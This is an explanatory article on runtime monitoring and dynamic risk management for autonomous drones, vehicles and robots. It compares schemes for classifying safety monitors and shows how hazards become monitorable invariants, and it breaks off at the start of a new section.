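# Runtime monitoring and dynamic risk management for autonomous systems: how monitoring tasks are classified and which research problems remain open

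## Why safety has to be managed while the system runs

Runtime monitoring means checking a machine or program while it operates. A component called a monitor observes the system and reports whether something is wrong. Dynamic risk management uses these reports to estimate the current risk during operation, and adjusts the system's behaviour to keep that risk acceptable. Engineers apply both to autonomous systems, which pursue a goal and choose their actions without a person directing each step. Most of the research concerns cars, aircraft and robots. Software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, raise many of the same problems, but there is less research on them.

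### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances, such as when a drone delivering parcels over a suburb flies too close to a person. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that the designers want to prevent. A cracked rotor is therefore a possible cause of a hazard, and a gust of wind is part of the environment. In the handbook's example, a chemical plant's release of toxic material is a hazard even if the wind carries the material away from the town and nobody is hurt.

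*Risk* is the probability of harm combined with its severity. According to ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, that probability depends on how exposed people are, whether a harmful event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the drone, that means how many people are under the route, how often the drone loses height, and whether anyone below has time to step aside. Some of these quantities change from minute to minute. The same drone with a failing battery poses a small risk over a reservoir and a large one over a school playground at noon. The guide defines *safety* as freedom from intolerable risk, so a safe drone still carries some risk.

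The drone's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, for example daylight, no rain, and wind below 10 metres per second. Its *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) splits a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. The drone's makers might claim that it will injure people no more often than a stated rate. Flight tests and motor failure records would be the evidence, and the argument would explain why this evidence supports that rate over this suburb.

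### Settling everything before release

Conventional safety engineering does nearly all of this work before the product ships. The procedure in the ISO/IEC guide starts with the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse. Engineers then list the hazards over the product's whole life, estimate the risk of each, and reduce any intolerable risk. They should first try to design hazards out, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on user instructions last, because people ignore instructions. Rushby describes the same pattern in traditional certification, where assessors want the software, its surroundings and all supporting documents in final form.

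Rushby writes the core of a safety case as a small formula:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the system, R is the safety requirement, the A's are assumptions about the world and the hardware, and ⊢ means "proves". The whole line means that if the assumptions hold, this system meets this requirement. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the assumptions, and before release engineers can't check whether they will hold in operation. Engineers can restrict the conditions of use, or they can assume the worst about whatever they don't know. Assuming the worst lets the proof hold in almost any conditions, but it makes the system slower or more cautious.

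Even certified software can rest on a false assumption. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild excursions because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. The unit that measures the aircraft's motion had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart procedure was written on the assumption that at most one would be faulty. Rushby's general remedy is to check assumptions while the system runs, but he concedes that this would not have worked here because recognising a faulty accelerometer was the hard part.

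### Why this fails for autonomous systems

The conventional method works well for a lift or a kettle. Rushby judged in 2008 that even airliners seldom had accidents in conditions their designers had anticipated. Autonomous systems more often meet conditions their designers did not anticipate, and Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, attribute the difficulty to complexity, machine learning and cooperation between systems.

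The complexity comes largely from the open environment, because designers cannot list every traffic situation in advance. A human driver used to handle the situations they had not foreseen, but an autonomous car without a driver to fall back on has to handle them itself. At level 3 of the car industry's automation scale, the driver is still a fallback, and may look away but must take over on request. Schneider and colleagues note that many people doubt this works in practice, because the car's sensors may not reach far enough ahead to give the driver time to understand the situation.

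A machine-learned component has no complete specification of correct behaviour to check it against. It learns its behaviour from data, and engineers use one to recognise pedestrians precisely because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every image. Its training also assumes that the world will resemble the training data. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a Vanderbilt dissertation, points out that deployment in an open world often violates this assumption and so invalidates the safety argument that depends on it.

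Cooperation between machines from different makers is less familiar. The best example is in farming, where a baler from one manufacturer can take over the speed and steering of a tractor from another, perhaps with help from a third company's sensor. Industry guidelines fix the interfaces, so the baler's maker knows how to command the tractor but not how reliably the tractor carries out those commands. Two machines that are each safe alone may not be safe together, and no one assessed the actual pair when writing either machine's safety case.

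The worst-case method handles some of these difficulties better than others. Sufficiently pessimistic assumptions can often cover an unknown tractor or an unlisted road situation, though they limit what the system can do. A learned component is harder to cover because, in the worst case, a pedestrian detector misses every pedestrian, and a car that had to be safe under that assumption could not drive at all.

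### What the worst case costs

A driverless shuttle must always be able to stop within the range of its sensors. If it needs one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, then at a speed of v metres per second it covers v metres while reacting and v²/10 metres while braking. Its highest safe speed is therefore 10 metres per second (36 km/h) in thick fog with 20 metres of visibility, and 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a clear day with 120 metres.

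A designer who has to fix one speed limit for all weather must choose 36 km/h, the limit for fog. A 54-kilometre route then takes 90 minutes every day. If fog comes on one day in twenty, a shuttle that adapts its speed to visibility averages 33 minutes. On the nineteen days without fog, the lower speed isn't needed to protect against it, though it would still make a crash less severe.

People who build these systems describe the same effect on real vehicles. *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), a press release from the German applied-research organisation Fraunhofer, mentions carmakers' pilot studies in which passengers found autonomous vehicles mostly slow and hesitant. *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones*, a project description from the technical university in Kaiserslautern, attributes "unacceptable availability" to worst-case risk assessment.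 Availability is the share of time in which a system delivers its normal function. Schneider and colleagues make the point about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe distances between cars. Engineers set the RSS parameters during development, and the car then applies them in every situation. Human drivers break the RSS rules quite often in ordinary traffic, so a car that always obeys them may drive too cautiously without necessarily making anyone safer.

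These claims all come from researchers who are proposing an alternative, and none includes figures. There is little doubt about the direction of the effect, but its size on real roads is uncertain.

Moving safety decisions into operation also adds a risk, because the monitors must then be safe too. If the shuttle's software misreads fog as clear air, it may drive at 108 km/h with 20 metres of visibility. The shuttle then travels 30 metres during the one second of reaction time, so it hits a stationary obstacle at full speed before the brakes engage. The fixed limit needed no fog sensor, but the adaptive shuttle is only as safe as its estimate of visibility.

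### The loop

The usual scheme for such systems comes from the management of large computer installations. Kephart and Chess of IBM described it in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), when the company feared that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to administer. A manager program repeatedly monitors the system it controls and its surroundings, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge.

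On the drone, one pass might go like this:

1. *Monitor.* Sensors report a rising wind, and a check on the battery shows that it is draining faster than the flight plan allows.
2. *Analyse.* The software estimates that the drone can still reach its destination but would have little charge left for a detour, and that the planned route crosses a crowded market.
3. *Plan.* It compares the options and selects a longer way round the market, ending at a nearer landing site.
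4. *Act.* The flight controller follows the new route.

Monitoring, in the narrow sense, is the first step, which consists of observing and reaching a verdict. Dynamic risk management then consists of estimating the risk and deciding what to do about it. Schneider and colleagues use "dynamic risk management" for the whole cycle, including monitoring, but the narrower usage is helpful because a correct verdict can still be followed by the wrong response.

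Rushby describes a case where a check and the response it triggered caused harm. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a violent upset when the display software received a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second. The reading was correct, but the software classed it as implausible and triggered a reset, which blanked the instruments when the pilots most needed them.

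### How the idea developed

Much of this work goes back to Simplex. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way for factories to install new control software without shutting down, with a simple, trusted controller ready to take over if the complex new one malfunctioned. Rushby applied the idea to certification, first in a 2007 paper on "just-in-time" certification and then in *Runtime Certification*, which proposed taking the assumptions and safety claims from the safety case and checking them in operation. Rushby intended these checks to add to testing before release, not replace it. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, Weiss and Trapp (2019) shifted the emphasis to performance. They argued that strict worst-case assumptions would make autonomous systems impossible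 to develop at reasonable cost, and that a system should instead assess its own safety at runtime and optimise its performance accordingly. The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE), where Schneider and colleagues work, has since divided the task into risk assessment, capability assessment and risk control.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation rests on a safety case and a safety management system, and it requires continuous in-service monitoring and reporting. The co-chair of the drafting group explained at a March session that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs,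 a website that follows vehicle regulation. This in-service monitoring collects evidence about vehicles already on the road, while an onboard monitor has a different job and perhaps a fraction of a second to do it.

### The layout of dynamic risk management

In the Fraunhofer IESE design, one channel performs the system's ordinary function, such as planning and following a route, while a parallel channel handles dynamic risk management. Both receive information about the surroundings from the same perception software. The risk management channel has three parts.

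| Part | What it works out | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic risk assessment | How dangerous the present situation and the intended actions are | The market on the route has filled with people |
| Dynamic capability assessment | Which safety guarantees the system can still give | With this battery, the drone can no longer guarantee a return to base |
| Dynamic risk control | How to stay safe while losing as little performance as possible | Fly round the market and land at the nearer site |

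The ordinary channel keeps its own safety rules. For instance, a car might keep using RSS while risk control adjusts RSS's distances to suit the situation. A driverless warehouse vehicle can apply the same principle, using the current work task or people's earlier movements at that spot to estimate whether someone is likely to step into its path and whether it needs to brake. Fraunhofer reported in a press release that this works "very well" in simple environments like warehouses and that Hitachi planned to use it on driverless forklifts. The release gives no measurements, and in 2023 the researchers were still adapting the method to road traffic.

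The shared perception software is the obvious weak point, because if it misses a pedestrian, the route planner and the risk assessment may too. Schneider and colleagues want perception to supply an estimate of its own uncertainty with each result, so that the other parts can allow for it. Even with these estimates, fog that blurs a camera image could both lower the estimate of what the system can do and raise the estimate of how dangerous the road is. Software that counts the same fog twice will drift back towards the excessive caution it was meant to correct.

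Capability assessment may also be easier to assure than risk assessment. It can consist of simple logical conditions that engineers write and check before release, as in the conditional safety certificates that the institute has developed for over ten years. Risk assessment may need learned models to predict what other people will do, and Schneider and colleagues call it an open question whether safety measures for such models can be as effective as those for conventional software. Their design therefore relies for safety on a final layer of simple, conventionally built protection. The more sophisticated layers above it should work well enough that this layer is rarely needed.

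## How monitoring tasks are classified

A single drone may carry monitors that have almost nothing in common. Suppose the drone that delivers parcels over a suburb has these five:

- A *geofence* raises an alarm when the drone leaves the area where it has permission to fly.
- A *sensor-rate check* raises an alarm when the lidar, which measures distances with laser light, sends no reading for more than a second.
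- An *image-brightness check* rejects camera images that are too dark or too bright.
- A *confidence threshold* rejects an answer from the drone's person detector when the model's own score for that answer is too low.
- A *waypoint check* raises an alarm when the drone takes too long to reach the next point on its route.

Researchers have classified runtime monitors in at least half a dozen ways, partly for historical reasons. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that engineers of fault-tolerant systems and machine-learning researchers developed their methods largely separately, with different concepts. Most of the schemes are compatible because they describe different aspects of a monitor. The vocabulary causes more confusion, since the same term can mean different things in two schemes.

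### By level of the system

Schirmer, Torens and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, sort monitors by how much of an aircraft and its use they cover. They took the lower three levels from the standards for developing civil aircraft. At the *item* level, a monitor checks one element, for example whether the lidar produces a value every second. At the *system* level, it checks a function that several items perform together, for example whether the accelerometer readings over the last second add up to the change in velocity. At the *aircraft* level, it compares the outputs of several systems, for example to check that the altimeter shows a climb within a second after the autopilot commands one.

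Autonomy made two more levels necessary. A *mission* monitor checks whether the aircraft is carrying out its task, such as flying to waypoint G via A and then B, and can still complete it. An *operation* monitor checks the rules that apply to every mission, such as the rule that the aircraft must start a safe landing within 30 seconds when an emergency helicopter enters the airspace. If the mission changes during a flight, the same operation rules still apply.

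The idea of an operation comes from a method for assessing drone flights developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The method separates the safety of the flight from the safety of the machine. Schirmer and colleagues give the example of a camera drone that fails and falls to the ground about once in a thousand hours. A certification authority would not call that aircraft safe, but it may be safe to fly it only over unpopulated land.

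The levels are mainly useful for traceability. Aviation standards require engineers to trace each requirement to a function and to the step that verifies it, and monitors arranged by the same levels fit into that record. The levels also show which verdicts depend on others. For example, the loss of lidar data is an item-level fault, but the mission monitor needs that information to determine whether the drone can still land at its destination.

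### By kind of property

Schirmer and colleagues also sort monitors by the kind of statement they check. The simplest statement is an arithmetic comparison, such as "the speed is below 10 metres per second". Four kinds of property go beyond that:

| Kind | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The order or timing of events | The lidar produces a value every second |
| Statistical | A quantity computed from many values | The one-second average of the altitude changes by at most five metres from one second to the next |
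| Parametrised | A rule that the monitor copies for each new object | The drone reaches every newly added waypoint within that waypoint's own time limit |
| Spatial | Places and the distances or connections between them | There is always an emergency landing site within one kilometre |

An engineer needs this classification to choose a language for specifying the property, because no existing language covers all four kinds. The kind of property also affects how much memory and computing time the monitor needs. A monitor can keep a running average in a fixed amount of memory, but to find the median over a period of time it has to store every value it receives, and the number of values may not be known in advance. Parametrised properties have the same problem. The designers don't know how many waypoints an operator will add, so they cannot set a limit on the monitor's memory or computing time.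 This could make it impossible to monitor the property on a small onboard computer.

The kinds overlap, as the paper acknowledges. A statistical property is usually temporal as well, because it draws on consecutive values.

### By the design of the monitoring tool

*Runtime verification* is the field that checks running systems against precise specifications. Falcone, Krstić and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy for Classifying Runtime Verification Tools*, describe its tools under seven headings:

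1. *Specification*: what counts as correct behaviour. Users write explicit specifications themselves. Implicit ones are built into the tool, such as the rule that a program must not use memory it has already released.
2. *Monitor*: how the tool turns a specification into a running check and reaches a verdict.
3. *Deployment*: whether the check runs during operation or afterwards on a log, and whether the system waits for the verdict.
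4. *Reaction*: whether the monitor only reports or also changes what the system does.
5. *Trace*: which observations the monitor receives, when it receives them, and whether any are missing.
6. *Interference*: how much the monitoring slows or disturbs the system.
7. *Application area*: for example debugging, testing or preventing failures.

Deployment and reaction matter a great deal for safety, but the other schemes mostly leave them out. If the drone's geofence runs synchronously, each steering command waits until the check has finished. This gives better protection but delays even harmless commands. If the geofence runs asynchronously, commands go through at once, and the alarm may come after the drone has crossed the boundary.

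Falcone and colleagues classified 60 tools, three times as many as in a version they presented in 2018. They sent tool authors a questionnaire with 28 questions, and on average 82% of the answers for a tool fitted the taxonomy's options. This is a reasonable but lenient test of the taxonomy, because the tools all came from the academic community it describes, and none were commercial. When the researchers tried tools that check only implicit specifications, at most 30% of the answers fitted.

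### By threat to a learned component

A learned component such as the drone's person detector, treated so far like any other part, can fail on an input that breaks no written rule. Dario and colleagues built their scheme around such failures. Their example is a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

They start from the space of all inputs that the model could receive, which for a camera means every possible image. Three regions of this space matter:

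- The *ODD* contains the images taken under conditions for which the designers built the component.
- The *in-distribution region* contains images drawn from the same statistical distribution as the training data. Anything else is out-of-distribution (OOD).
- The *model scope* contains the images on which this particular model gives a correct answer. Anything else is out-of-model-scope (OMS).

Let O stand for the ODD, D for the in-distribution region and M for the model scope. An input x then poses one of three threats:

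- ODD violation: x ∉ O
- OOD threat: x ∈ O, but x ∉ D
- in-distribution error: x ∈ D, but x ∉ M

Here ∈ means "lies in" and ∉ means "does not lie in". Take a person detector with an ODD of dry daylight, trained on photographs without snow:

| Image | Detector's answer | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| A person on a bare street by day | Finds the person | No threat |
| A person on a bare street by day | Misses the person | In-distribution error |
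| A person on a snowy street on a sunny day | Finds the person | OOD threat, but the model generalises |
| A person on a snowy street on a sunny day | Misses the person | OOD threat that causes a failure |
| A person on a street at night | Either | ODD violation |

A threat does not always cause a failure. For example, a monitor that rejects every snowy image will also reject the ones that the detector handles well.

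Dario and colleagues draw the training data region, D, inside the ODD region, O, because developers are supposed to collect training data that represents the ODD. This nesting is partly a choice, since a training set can include conditions outside the ODD and the two regions are in principle independent. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images for their runway detector, about 64%, met the ODD they had adopted, and they removed the rest before training. They also draw the model scope inside the ODD because images outside the ODD should never reach the model, even though it may well be right about some of them.

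The three regions differ in how well engineers can know them. Engineers can write down an ODD, at least in part, and estimate the training distribution from the training data. They cannot find the boundary of the model scope in practice, because they would need the correct answer for every possible image, so a monitor can only look for signs that the model has left its scope.

Each threat has its own type of monitor:

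- An *ODD monitor* checks written rules about the operating conditions before the model runs, often with the help of other sensors. Because it consists of rules, engineers can verify it by conventional methods.
- An *OOD monitor* compares the input with the training data, also before the model runs. Dario and colleagues allow it to use only the input and accompanying data such as the aircraft's position.
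- An *OMS monitor* examines what the model has computed, either in its intermediate layers or in its output. Its developers should judge it by whether it catches wrong answers.

Dario and colleagues define OOD monitors more narrowly than is common. Many published "OOD detectors" read the values inside a neural network, and their scheme moves all of these to the OMS category. They argue that an unusual internal value could come from a strange image or from an error by the model on an ordinary one, and that the monitor cannot distinguish the two. The argument is sound, but the cause may not matter to a pilot who needs to know whether to trust the model's answer.

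This classification does not cover some failures. For example, a hardware fault in the computer that runs the model can corrupt an answer without changing the image.

### A finer list of threats

A survey with three of the same researchers among its authors divides the threats further. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, distinguish these types:

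- *In-distribution errors* occur on ordinary inputs. The best image classifier that the survey lists for ImageNet, a standard test, scored close to 91%, so it was wrong about roughly one test image in eleven.
- *Novelty* means that the object belongs to no category the model knows. A model trained on a set of street scenes with no category for dogs cannot label a dog crossing the road correctly.
- *Covariate shift* changes how the input looks but not what it shows. Fog, dusk and a noisy sensor all have this effect.
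- *Semantic shift* involves known categories with unfamiliar features or in unfamiliar situations. Examples are pedestrians in winter coats, for a detector trained in summer, and an overturned truck.
- *Adversarial inputs* are ones that somebody has altered on purpose to make the model fail, for instance by painting lines on a road so that a car takes them for lane markings.

Ferreira and colleagues group threats together if similar methods can detect or counter them, so the distinctions have practical consequences. Noise-removal software or a backup sensor may correct a covariate shift. Neither helps with a novel object, such as an overturned truck, because the model cannot produce a correct answer for it. The response to a novel object therefore must not depend on getting a better answer from the model.

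Dario and colleagues use a shorter list. They count novel categories as semantic shift and mention adversarial inputs as one source of in-distribution errors. The two lists share authors, so the shorter one is probably a simplification, not a change of mind. But because the lists differ, two papers can both report results on "semantic shift" after testing different things.

### By place of attachment

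Ferreira and colleagues classify monitors by how they connect to the model rather than by threat, because many detection methods work against several threats.

An *internal* monitor is part of the model. Its developers train the model to report how far to trust each answer, or to refuse when it is unsure. Training both functions together can improve performance, but any change to the monitor then means retraining the whole model. An *external* monitor is a separate component, which a different team can add later. It may read any of the following:

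- *The model's input.* Such a monitor needs no access to the model. For the same reason, it has trouble predicting which inputs this particular model will get wrong.
- *The internal representation*, meaning the values that the model's hidden layers compute. They hold more information about how the model has interpreted the input, but the survey found no agreement on which layer to read, and results varied from one data set to another.
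- *The output.* Reading it is usually cheap, and it is what the rest of the system acts on, but it holds the least detail.
- *Other sensors.* A lidar can confirm whether the shapes in a camera-based map of the scene are plausible. It cannot help much with purely semantic questions, such as which kind of animal is in the picture.

Anyone with a diagram of the system can apply this scheme, because the diagram shows how each monitor is connected. The threat a monitor addresses, by contrast, depends partly on what its designers intended.

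### By the regulator's targets

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides monitoring in a similar way in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which sets objectives for companies seeking approval to use machine learning in aviation. The system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, its outputs within the specified performance limits, and the confidence in those outputs at the specified level. It should also make the monitoring results available for recording.

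Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, identify a third monitoring target in EASA's guidance, the *situation representation*. For a neural network, they take this to mean the features the model computes between input and output. The three targets (input, output and situation representation) correspond closely to the places where Ferreira and colleagues attach external monitors. However, Ferreira and colleagues describe where a monitor can attach, whereas an applicant may have to monitor the targets in EASA's guidance.

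The concept paper is not yet binding. It covers assistance to humans and teamwork between humans and AI, and leaves "advanced automation" to a later document. In November 2025 EASA followed it with proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. The aviation news outlet AIN reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) that this proposal also prepares for rules on assistance and teaming. A drone that flies itself goes beyond both categories, so its makers can use the three targets only as a guide to what the agency is likely to want.

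### What each scheme is for

Machine learning also runs in online services, where physical safety is seldom the main worry. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies, including industry blogs and white papers. They group what people monitor into data, model behaviour, operations and infrastructure, and responsible use. Responsible use includes fairness and privacy, which none of the aviation schemes has a class for, so a program could pass every check in those schemes and still leak customers' records.

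| Scheme | Question it answers | Classes | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schirmer and colleagues, levels | How much of the system does the monitor cover? | Item, system, aircraft, mission, operation | Tracing monitors to requirements |
| Schirmer and colleagues, properties | What kind of statement does it check? | Temporal, statistical, parametrised, spatial | Choosing a specification language |
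| Falcone and colleagues | How does the tool work? | Seven headings, with a choice under each | Comparing tools |
| Dario and colleagues | Which threat to the model should it catch? | ODD, OOD, OMS | Finding threats that no monitor covers |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Where does it connect to the model? | Internal; external on input, representation, output or other sensors | Deciding who can build it and with what access |
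| EASA | What should an applicant monitor? | Input, output, situation representation | Preparing for approval |
| Naveed and colleagues | Which aspect of a service does it cover? | Data, model behaviour, operations and infrastructure, responsible use | Running machine learning in production |

### Five monitors in six schemes

The five monitors on the drone show how well the safety schemes work in practice. A question mark in the next table means another answer is defensible.

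| Monitor | Threat | Level | Property | Attachment | Specification in Falcone's taxonomy | EASA target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | ODD? | Operation | Spatial? | Other sensor? | Explicit, current value | Input? |
| Sensor-rate check | None? | Item | Temporal | Input? | Explicit, physical time | Input? |
| Image-brightness check | OOD? | Item | Plain comparison? | Input | Explicit, current value | Input |
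| Confidence threshold | OMS | System? | Plain comparison | Output? | Explicit, current value | Output |
| Waypoint check | None | Mission | Parametrised? | None | Explicit, physical time | None? |

The brightness check is an ODD monitor if the drone's makers wrote the permitted range into its ODD, and an OOD monitor if they derived the range from the training images. The code and the numbers in it may be identical in both cases. Both labels appear in the literature. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested image properties such as brightness in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, and Dario and colleagues adapted the method as their example of an OOD monitor. EASA avoids this ambiguity by including both the range and the distribution of the inputs in the boundaries of the ODD.

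How the geofence is classified depends on why the boundary is there. EASA's definition of an ODD mentions geographical restrictions, so a boundary around the suburb for which the makers designed the detector belongs to the ODD. If the boundary only marks the end of the flight permit, the detector works equally well on both sides, and crossing it poses no threat to the model. Even the label "spatial" is doubtful, because Schirmer and colleagues reserve it for properties that need a model of places and the links between them, and a comparison with one fixed boundary does not need one. They list the addition of a new no-fly zone during flight under parametrised properties.

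A confidence threshold can be classified in more than one way. The model is an item if engineers treat it as a single unit, while the whole function of detecting people, including the camera and software, is a system. A separate component that reads the model's score is an external monitor, but part of the monitor is internal if the developers trained the model to produce that score as a measure of its own reliability.

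A team that planned its monitors by threat alone could easily leave out the waypoint check and the sensor-rate check. A headwind can make the drone late even if its detector has been right about every image. When the lidar stops sending data, there is no input to place inside or outside any region, so the threat scheme covers this failure only if the ODD includes a minimum sensor rate. Planning by level would prompt the team to include both checks, but not to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the model gets wrong. Levels and threats are therefore the most useful pair to combine for a system with learned components.

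### The clash over OOD and model scope

Two papers from spring 2026, both about finding a runway in camera images, use the central terms in incompatible ways. Dario and colleagues use "OOD monitoring" to mean checking only the input. Valentin and colleagues use it to mean checking the output, and give the example of running several models and comparing their answers, which Dario and colleagues would call OMS monitoring.

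Papers also define model scope differently. Dario and colleagues define it by whether the model's output is correct. Valentin and colleagues call an input in scope if the model's internal representation contains the features on which its answers normally rely, such as the edges and markings of a runway. They call other inputs out of model scope (OOMS).

The definitions conflict on some images. To test their monitor, Valentin and colleagues made images in which all four corners of the runway lay outside the frame. They class these as out-of-model-scope inputs, but the ODD in the other paper requires a fully visible runway, so the same images would be ODD violations there. The definitions also conflict when the runway is in plain view and the expected features are present, but the model places the corners several pixels from their true positions. Valentin and colleagues note that errors above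 two pixels may shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. Such an image is out of scope if scope depends on the model's correctness, but in scope if it depends on the features, in which case the monitor should let it through.

The definition based on features can be applied during flight, whereas the one based on correctness cannot, because nobody on board knows the correct answer. Correctness is still the better standard for judging a monitor, because wrong answers endanger the aircraft. A high score at recognising images without a runway is not evidence that a monitor will detect when a runway's position has been wrongly identified.

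Naveed and colleagues use OOD even more broadly, to cover novel, corrupted, drifting and adversarial inputs. Ferreira and colleagues, by contrast, define an adversarial input as altered in-distribution data. Readers comparing detection rates across papers first have to check what each team counted as OOD.

### What a requirement for a monitor must state

An engineer can't build a monitor from its class name alone. For example, "geofence" doesn't specify whether the monitor warns an operator or lands the drone. Whichever classification scheme a team uses, the requirement for a monitor has to specify five points.

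The requirement should state what the monitor observes. For the brightness check, this might be the average brightness of each image from the downward camera, at ten images per second. The requirement should also cover missing images, since a check that runs only when an image arrives will never report that the camera has stopped.

The monitor compares its observation with a reference, such as a written limit, the training data, another sensor or a formal specification. Stating the source of the reference resolves most of the ambiguities in the table of monitors. It also lets engineers see when to revise the monitor. A range taken from training data may need to change whenever they retrain the model, while a limit in the flight permit does not.

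The *deadline for a verdict* is separate from any time limit in the rule itself. If the rule allows the lidar to go one second without sending data, the requirement must also specify how soon after that second the alarm has to come. At 15 metres per second, the drone travels 7.5 metres during a half-second delay.

The requirement needs to limit both how often the monitor misses real problems and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose the makers set the brightness range to exclude the darkest 1% and the brightest 1% of the training images. About 2% of ordinary images will then fail the check, which at ten images per second means about 720 false alarms an hour. If the monitor waits for three rejections in a row, the expected number would fall to about 0.3 an hour (36,000 × 0.02³) if rejections were independent. The true figure will be higher because consecutive images look alike. Waiting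 for the third image also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds.

The drone's response might be to record the event, ignore the image, ask an operator, stop its descent or land. The choice affects how strict the other limits must be. If the drone only logs dark images, 720 false alarms an hour are a nuisance, but if each one makes it abandon its landing, it will hardly ever deliver a parcel.

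## Deciding what to monitor

A team can write a complete requirement for the drone's brightness check and still be monitoring the wrong thing. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) observe in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* that engineers often monitor whatever information they have, or choose what to monitor by judgement alone. Neither approach helps them explain to an assessor why their monitors are enough. They can instead work from the hazards to something a sensor can measure, or look for events that would undermine the safety case.

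### From a hazard to a measurable condition

A hazard analysis usually gives an objective in ordinary words, such as "the robot must not hit a person", but the monitor needs a condition on quantities it can observe. Ferreira and colleagues explain that the monitor for a mobile robot in a factory can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects.

Suppose the robot drives at speed v, reacts after a time t and brakes at a rate b, while a person walks towards it at speed u. The monitor must brake as soon as the distance d to the obstacle falls to

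d = vt + v²/(2b) + u(t + v/b)

The separation at which the robot must start braking is the sum of the distance it covers while reacting, the distance it covers while braking, and the distance the person walks before it stops. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.05 metres to stop. A person walking at 5 km/h covers 1.7 metres in that time, so the monitor has to trigger braking at about 2.7 metres, and more than half of that distance depends on the assumed walking speed.

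Machin and colleagues at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure, which they describe in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016). Engineers first take each step of the robot's planned tasks and apply guide words such as "no", "later" or "other than" to find possible deviations. For example, if a robot presents its gripper to a worker later than expected, the worker may have stopped paying attention, and the gripper may hit them. For one mobile robot with an arm, the analysis produced 100 lines of deviations that could cause harm. From these, the team derived 13 *safety invariants*, conditions that must always hold.

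One invariant was that the arm must be folded whenever the platform drives at or above a speed V₀:

(arm folded) ∨ (v < V₀)

Here ∨ means "or". The robot violates the invariant if its arm is extended at V₀ or above, and SMOF treats that state as catastrophic. The monitor has to act earlier, so the engineers add a margin just below V₀. This gives three speed bands and two arm positions, or six states in total. Three of the six are *warning states*, from which the robot could reach the catastrophic state in a single step:

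| Arm | Speed | What could happen next | Suitable intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | In the margin | The speed reaches V₀ | Brake |
| Folded | In the margin | The arm extends as the speed reaches V₀ | Lock the arm |
| Folded | V₀ or above | The arm extends | Lock the arm |

The width of the margin comes from a worst-case calculation. If the robot can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, and the monitor and brakes together need 0.3 seconds to take effect, its speed can rise by 0.3 metres per second after it enters the margin, so the margin must be at least that wide. The monitor must also brake as soon as the speed enters the margin, because a robot that has been in it for a while may already be just below V₀.

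Braking in all three warning states would also be safe, but the robot could then never drive fast, even with its arm folded. SMOF therefore also requires the rules to be *permissive*, meaning that the robot can still reach every non-catastrophic state. A search program tries combinations of interventions and uses a model checker, a tool that explores every possible sequence of states, to keep those that are both safe and permissive. Engineers then check whether the rules for different invariants conflict. For example, a car can't always obey both a rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front and a rule to speed up when the car behind is too close.

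LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* lists three industrial robots the team has applied SMOF to. One of them, from the French company Sterela, drives along airport runways at night and measures the brightness of the lamps. The hazard analysis covered 1,623 possible deviations and yielded ten serious hazards, but the monitor handles only four of them. Operating rules cover five, including the hazard that the runway is still open to planes, and the robot's mechanical structure covers the last.

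One of the four hazards the monitor covered was that nobody could clear the runway for an emergency landing. No sensor measures this, but the robot regularly transmits its position, and an operator who knows where it is can fetch it. The invariant therefore became that the robot must not move while communication is down.

The engineers changed the robot to address the collision hazard. Its light sensor, mounted on a side arm, has to pass 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps. The two original laser scanners could not distinguish low obstacles from tall ones, and the monitor could intervene only by stopping the robot completely. A monitor with that equipment would have been safe, but the robot would never have measured a lamp. The engineers added a third scanner and an intervention that prevents the robot from steering towards the lamps. They could do this because they applied SMOF before the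 design was final.

### When the condition depends on meaning

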